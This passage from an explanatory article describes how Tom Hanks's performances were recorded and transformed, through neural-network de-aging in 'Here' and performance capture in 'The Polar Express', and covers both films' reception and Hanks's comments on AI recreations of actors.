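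The networks sometimes produced what Jo Plaete, Metaphysic's effects supervisor, called "Tom's brother or cousin" instead of Hanks. Training on too many pictures of other people, even similar-looking ones, can cause this problem, according to Animation Magazine's *The VFX of Here* (2024). Metaphysic's engineers and artists corrected it by changing the training pictures and the design of the networks. The actors in *Here* also reviewed their younger faces and helped shape them, unlike Kennedy and Lennon, who had died before *Forrest Gump* was made.

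### What the crew saw

Metaphysic also built a faster, lower-resolution version that worked during filming. A cable ran from the main camera to a cabin beside the stage, where four people looked after the computers. One monitor on set showed the actors as they were, and another showed them young. The system needed no dots on the actors' faces and no extra cameras, unlike the performance capture that Zemeckis had used on *The Polar Express*.

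Baillie said the de-aged picture arrived about six frames late, or a quarter of a second. Creative Bloq's *This is how AI helped radically de-age Tom Hanks* puts the delay at two frames. Baillie's figure is more convincing because he also described delaying the sound by six frames during playback to match the actors' lips.

The preview mattered because Metaphysic was replacing faces, and Hanks, in his mid-sixties, still had to move like a teenager. After each take he checked the monitors and might see that he had been shuffling or needed to stand straighter, or sometimes that he had overacted his youth. The costume and make-up departments also used the preview, and Plaete was surprised that Zemeckis watched it more than the unaltered picture.

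### What artists still had to fix

The final version used larger networks that took about a second to produce each frame. Plaete compared this with 25 hours for a frame of conventional computer graphics. But the output still needed work. Eyelids droop with age, and a network could turn Hanks's older eyelids into a squint on the younger face. It could also get the lips wrong on a quick sound such as "p", when part of the movement happened between frames.

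Artists corrected these mistakes with sliders that changed the network's output, such as by opening an eye or shifting the gaze. The networks tended to pull the actors' eyes straight towards the lens, but Zemeckis likes his actors to look close to it, not into it. Baillie estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that the method got a face 98% right ten times as fast as conventional graphics, leaving the last 2% to the artists.

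Kisses were difficult because one face covered part of the other. The artists painted out the actor in front, roughly reconstructed the hidden face, replaced it with the younger one and then put the front actor back. When an actor turned away from the camera, the network could see too few facial features. The artists took the last good frame of the younger face, projected it onto a rough three-dimensional head and tracked that head through the turn. *Forrest Gump*, thirty years earlier, had also required artists to make a separate image follow moving footage.

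The filmmakers changed the voices as well. Respeecher, a voice-software company, and Skywalker Sound made the actors sound younger, fxguide's *fxpodcast #379* reports.

### Reception

*Here* cost between $45 million and $50 million and grossed about $16 million. Only 35% of 187 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. Many complaints had little to do with the faces. *Rolling Stone* thought the fixed camera had become a gimmick, and other critics found the story sentimental or undramatic.

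The faces in *Here* impressed some writers who followed the technology or liked the film. AARP's *'Forrest Gump' Couple Tom Hanks and Robin Wright* found the ageing and de-ageing "spectacularly convincing", and PetaPixel's *This is The Insane De-Aging Tech Used in Tom Hanks’ Movie ‘Here’* (2025) called the film a leap forward for the technique. In February 2025 the Visual Effects Society gave Metaphysic's team its Emerging Technology Award. The film was still not a success with audiences, who had to care about the couple as well as find their faces convincing.

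Metaphysic's chief executive, Tom Graham, told Kell (2023), in *How A.I. is reshaping the way movies are made*, that the company's results would be cheaper and more realistic than conventional effects. He was selling the technology, so the company's win in a paid test against competitors is better evidence than his promise.

Baillie tells people who are uneasy about such tools that the tools do not work without "the soul of the performer". The 2022 test gives this claim some support. The production also hired doubles to repeat Hanks's scene, hoping to avoid de-aging his neck, ears and arms. The doubles acted to his recorded voice while he stood by and directed them, but Baillie could see at once that it was not Hanks.

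## What did The Polar Express record of Hanks, and how was it used?

In *The Polar Express* (2004), made twenty years before *Here*, Zemeckis kept Hanks's acting but replaced his appearance altogether. The film is entirely computer-generated, and Hanks's recorded movements animate several characters, including a train conductor and an eight-year-old boy. The film is based on Chris Van Allsburg's picture book about a boy who doubts that Santa Claus exists and rides a magical train to the North Pole.

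### Neither live action nor animation

Zemeckis told Biskind (2004), writing for *Vanity Fair*, that he thought a live-action version would cost a billion dollars. It would have needed children, a steam locomotive and the North Pole, all at night. He also told the film site CHUD that live action would lose the look of Van Allsburg's paintings, which he considered the source of the book's emotion, and that the whole production would depend on finding one exceptional child actor.

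Keyframe animation could have imitated the paintings, but Zemeckis thought it suited talking rabbits better than people. He also wanted Hanks to act the parts with his whole body. Jerome Chen, a senior effects supervisor on the film, told the trade magazine StudioDaily that Zemeckis wanted "to direct actors, not animators." In an ordinary animated film, Hanks would have supplied a voice, as he did for Woody, and animators would have chosen the gestures.

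Chen's employer, Sony Pictures Imageworks, compared three methods on 10 July 2002. On one stage, Hanks and a child actor played a scene in a real bedroom set. Artists then painted over 12 frames in the style of the book, and software used the movement in the footage to extend the paint to the frames in between. On another stage, costumed actors performed in front of a plain coloured screen so that artists could add everything else later. According to *From Mocap To Movie* (Bredow, Gordan and colleagues, 2005), the team abandoned this version because nobody could plan the lighting, make-up or camera angles without knowing how much of each actor would stay in the picture.

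On the third stage, which was almost empty, Hanks wore a tight suit and reflective dots for motion capture, which records a performer's movement as data that can animate a digital character. Ken Ralston, the other senior supervisor, recalled that the live-action test "took forever" and the capture test took "no time at all."

Only the work on the stage was quick. In *'The Polar Express' Diary*, Schaub, the film's animation supervisor, wrote that eight finished shots took three months. Hanks had to act each scene to record his body, then again to record his face, matching his first performance. The recorded movement was shaky, and the filters that smoothed it also removed some of the acting.

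Zemeckis still chose motion capture that September, but he refused to keep joining heads and bodies that had been recorded separately. Imageworks and Vicon, a maker of capture equipment, therefore developed a system that recorded an actor's head and body in a single performance. The filmmakers called this performance capture.

### From Hanks's face to a digital one

The artists needed a three-dimensional computer model of each main performer's shape, so they scanned and photographed Hanks in his costumes. For Santa and the hobo, he also wore make-up, false features and a fat suit, according to Computer Graphics World's *Locomotion* (2004).

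Infrared cameras recorded Hanks's movements by picking up reflections from markers on the actors' faces and suits. Fifteen make-up artists glued on the tiny face markers, following a map so that each one went in the same place every day. A single camera records a marker only as a dot in a flat image, but a computer can use the cameras' positions to combine several views and calculate where the marker is in space. The system recorded 60 frames a second.

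Published accounts give 151 or 152 markers for the face, when most systems used 30 to 60, but they differ on the body. Computer Graphics World gives 32 markers, Chen told Desowitz there were 48 (*All Aboard the CG 'Polar Express'*, 2004), and Bredow and colleagues give both 54 and 72. The number may have varied between stages, since the two larger stages recorded only bodies.

Hanks did most of the acting used in the film on a stage ten feet square with 64 linked cameras, eight for the body and 56 for the face. The cameras were 16 to 26 feet away, so he could turn and walk about, whereas in ordinary facial capture the actor sat still with cameras two or three feet away. Other accounts give 72 or 74 cameras, probably because the crew kept adding them. Schaub says 64 were enough for one performer and 72 for four.

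The small stage gave actors only ten feet to walk, so for a 60-foot scene the crew recorded the whole action on a larger stage and then repeated it on the small one in six pieces, which the artists joined together. The cameras also could not record faces less than three feet from the floor, so when the children fall over as the train brakes, the actors had to perform the fall again on a raised platform.

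A single take could produce 3 gigabytes of data, and the production recorded about 50 gigabytes a day. The motion-capture supervisor told StudioDaily that six months of his work on the *Matrix* films had produced less than 10 gigabytes. Chen guessed 80 gigabytes a minute when he spoke to Desowitz, which cannot be right if the daily total was 50. Memory limited takes to two and a half minutes with two actors, or two minutes with four.

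The digital face then had to move as Hanks's had. Alberto Menache, who designed the face software, took 80 photographs of Hanks making different expressions and traced on waxed paper where he thought the muscles were. From this he built a digital face with about 300 muscles. When Hanks smiled, the markers around his mouth moved, and the software calculated from their movement how much each muscle had tightened or stretched.

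The software passed the character these muscle values instead of the positions of the dots. Every character had the same number of muscles, arranged to fit its own face. A muscle that tightened at the corner of Hanks's mouth could therefore lift the corner of a child's much smaller mouth. Similar software fitted his body movements to skeletons of other proportions.

The method failed when a character's proportions differed too much from the actor's. Michael Jeter played both the train's engineer, who is eight feet tall, and its fireman, who is four feet tall. His movements didn't give either character a believable weight, so animators created both performances by hand.

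### The camera and the animators

Zemeckis chose his camera angles after the acting was over. The artists put Hanks's body movements onto rough figures in a digital copy of the set. A camera operator, Robert Presley, then turned two wheels like those on a real camera mount to pan or tilt the view on his monitor. The figures did not yet have moving faces, so video of the actors' faces played around the edges of the screen. Zemeckis could film one performance as a wide shot and again as a close-up, and the digital Hanks would do exactly the same thing each time. The artists processed the facial data only for the shots he kept.

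Animators still had to add the movements the markers missed. Hanks had no markers on his eyeballs, tongue or fingers, and those on his eyelids disappeared under a fold of skin whenever he opened his eyes. Animators animated the eyes by hand, copying close-up video of Hanks, and software reshaped the surrounding skin to match. They could switch between the recorded movement and their own within a shot without altering the original recording.

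Zemeckis nevertheless said of the process that "there's no animation," according to the Montana Standard. Schaub, whose team grew to 40 animators, called the result a hybrid and estimated that capture provided 70% to 80% of a performance. His account is more convincing because it includes details the publicity left out. For example, when Zemeckis wanted a character to do something different, he sometimes had the animators change the performance instead of calling the actor back.

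### Playing the conductor and the boy

In one scene the conductor hands the boy a ticket, and Hanks plays both of them. The crew had built the sets at normal size for adult roles and at 120% for adults playing children. On the larger set, a six-foot actor is as tall relative to the furniture as a five-foot person would normally be. That is still too tall for a boy of eight, so the artists had to shrink the movements further on the computer.

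Hanks first played the conductor on the normal-sized set, opposite a stand-in for the boy. Zemeckis had to choose the conductor's take during the shoot because Hanks needed to respond to it when he played the boy. Hanks then moved to the larger set, where another adult stood in for the conductor. The stand-in was not tall enough for Hanks to look up at as a child would, so Hanks looked at a ball on top of a three-foot rod attached to the stand-in's backpack.

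The artists then placed both performances in one digital set. The boy's arms were shorter than Hanks's, so a hand that had reached a prop on the stage could miss it in the film. The artists had to adjust the movement until the boy's hand reached the ticket.

Hanks also plays both characters when the boy meets the hobo on the roof of the train. American Cinematographer (2004) describes how the director of photography, Don Burgess, used an instrument that normally charts the sun's position to work out where each character should look. Although Hanks had no camera to play to, he had to leave enough time in his actions and lines if Zemeckis planned to swing the view from the hobo to the boy.

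Sources differ on how many characters Hanks played. Biskind lists the conductor, Santa, the hobo and the boy. Mental Floss' *9 Festive Facts About ‘The Polar Express’* adds the boy's father to make five. Lists of six also include a Scrooge puppet, but animators moved the puppet by hand.

### Whose face and voice?

The boy moves like Hanks, but he was not modeled from a scan of Hanks and does not speak in his voice. Biskind reported that the artists could not shrink a scan of an adult into a convincing seven-year-old, so they scanned a child actor who resembled the young Hanks. Chen told Desowitz that they first scanned Hanks's son, who looked more like his mother, and later designed an original face. StudioDaily calls the final model a hybrid, which fits both accounts. The artists then made the boy's eyebrows and mouth more like Hanks's, because Hanks acts a great deal with his forehead and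 his expressions carried over better to similar features.

Zemeckis tried changing the pitch and tone of Hanks's voice, but it never sounded like a child's, so Daryl Sabara dubbed the boy. Hanks voices that character only as the adult narrator. Josh Hutcherson stood in for the boy in some scenes, according to CinemaBlend's *The Polar Express*. The production used the children's recorded movements mainly for reference.

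### Acting without a costume

Hanks compared the work to rehearsing a play in the round, with the audience on every side. He did not have to repeat a scene for each camera angle, and he could ride on the roof of a speeding train without getting cold or wearing a safety harness. He told CHUD that the cast had performed "ten or fifteen minute plays." The small stage could not record takes nearly that long, so he was probably thinking of run-throughs or of several takes together.

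Hanks missed having a costume, because its weight and movement help an actor find a character. The crew had made him a see-through conductor's uniform, but he used it only a couple of times. At first he spoke too loudly because he was trying to fill the empty space. After each take he had to wait while the crew counted the markers on his face, because if one fell off, the computer could show Santa's cheek stretching down to the floor.

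Kissing was impossible to record properly because the markers on the two faces came together. Hanks said the computer produced "one big head that looks like a banana." The artists on *Here* also had trouble with kisses.

### Reception and the uncanny valley

A source close to the production told Biskind that the film cost about $93 million, while *Variety* put the budget at more than $165 million. Later accounts put it at $165 million to $170 million. The film grossed $286 million in its initial release and $329 million including re-releases. Because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, the initial release was not a great success for such an expensive film.

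Slightly more than half of the reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. Roger Ebert gave the film four stars and enjoyed its slight creepiness. Other critics found the people lifeless. Viewers judge the conductor as a man, so a stiff face bothers them more on him than on a cartoon cowboy. *The Polar Express* became a standard example of the uncanny valley, which Baillie later wanted to avoid on *Here*.

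MIT Technology Review's *Freeze Frame*, by contrast, said that with a little squinting the conductor *was* Hanks, "down to his playful eyes and wrinkled brow."

Chen replied that the film was "not a photorealistic attempt", and Ralston said the makers wanted something between a cartoon and a photograph. That aim explains the smooth, painted skin, but it does not answer the complaint that the characters seem dead, since Ralston also said that "true human emotion had to come through."

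The eyes were probably part of the problem. Zemeckis told Biskind that the process captured "what goes on behind his eyes", but the markers recorded the eyes worst. Schaub found that characters in the finished images did not always look where the animators had intended, and his team had time to correct only the most important shots. No experiment has shown that the eyes caused the reaction.

The film's technical reputation has lasted better. befores & afters' *‘The Polar Express’ is 20. Here’s a fantastic behind the scenes document* (2024) called it a turning point for motion capture and virtual camerawork. The film came out five years before James Cameron's *Avatar*, which took performance capture much further.

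### Stored faces

A month before the film opened, Biskind imagined stars being scanned every ten years. Brad Pitt at 50 could then play a man of 20, and Sean Connery could return as the James Bond of *Dr. No*. Biskind also suggested building a digital Marilyn Monroe from her old films and hiring Halle Berry to act the part. Hanks liked the idea that actors would no longer be limited by their bodies, and said Meryl Streep could play Abraham Lincoln.

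Biskind correctly predicted that older stars would play their younger selves, but *Here* used Hanks's old films and photographs rather than stored scans, so nobody had needed to plan ahead. Biskind's version also needed a living performer, because a scan supplies an actor's shape but not the acting.

In May 2023, Adam Buxton asked Hanks on *The Adam Buxton Podcast* whether he had placed legal limits on AI recreations of his performances. Hanks said "we saw this coming" and that *The Polar Express* was the first film he had made with "a huge amount of our own data locked in a computer", meaning the actors' appearance.

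For *The Polar Express*, Imageworks had scans of Hanks in several costumes, a map of his facial muscles and a large store of his recorded movements. *Forrest Gump* had already combined film of him with other film, and *Toy Story* had used his voice. His comments from 2004 show that he had thought about the consequences, though he talked about new parts for actors and not about who would own their faces. Imageworks' data would not have been enough to create a new performance, because it held only movements he had already made and left out those of his eyes. Somebody would have had to act or animate anything new.

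Hanks wrongly placed the film "back around the year 2000", in the transcript published by the fact-checking site Snopes. The first capture test took place in July 2002. The main shoot ran from January to April 2003 according to Schaub, but began in June 2003 according to other accounts. Hanks may have been remembering the start of the project, since Zemeckis said in 2004 that Hanks had sent him the book about four years earlier.

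Hanks told Buxton that he could pitch seven films in which he would be 32 years old. He added that he could be hit by a bus and "performances can go on and on." An entertainment site turned this into a headline saying that he would keep making films after his death. Snopes rated the claim false because Hanks had said only that this was possible, not that he would do it. Hanks thought audiences could tell the difference, but doubted that all of them would care.

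In June 2026 Hanks applied the same thought to Woody, telling *Entertainment Weekly* that everything he had recorded for *Toy Story* was "on digital media somewhere", so the studio could put together any dialogue it wanted. TheWrap's *Tom Hanks Admits It’s ‘Scary’ to Think Disney Could Make ‘Toy Story’* reports that he and Tim Allen, who voices Buzz Lightyear, both called an AI-generated sequel "a scary thought." It would be easier to continue Woody without Hanks than to continue the conductor without him, because animators already create everything about Woody except the voice.
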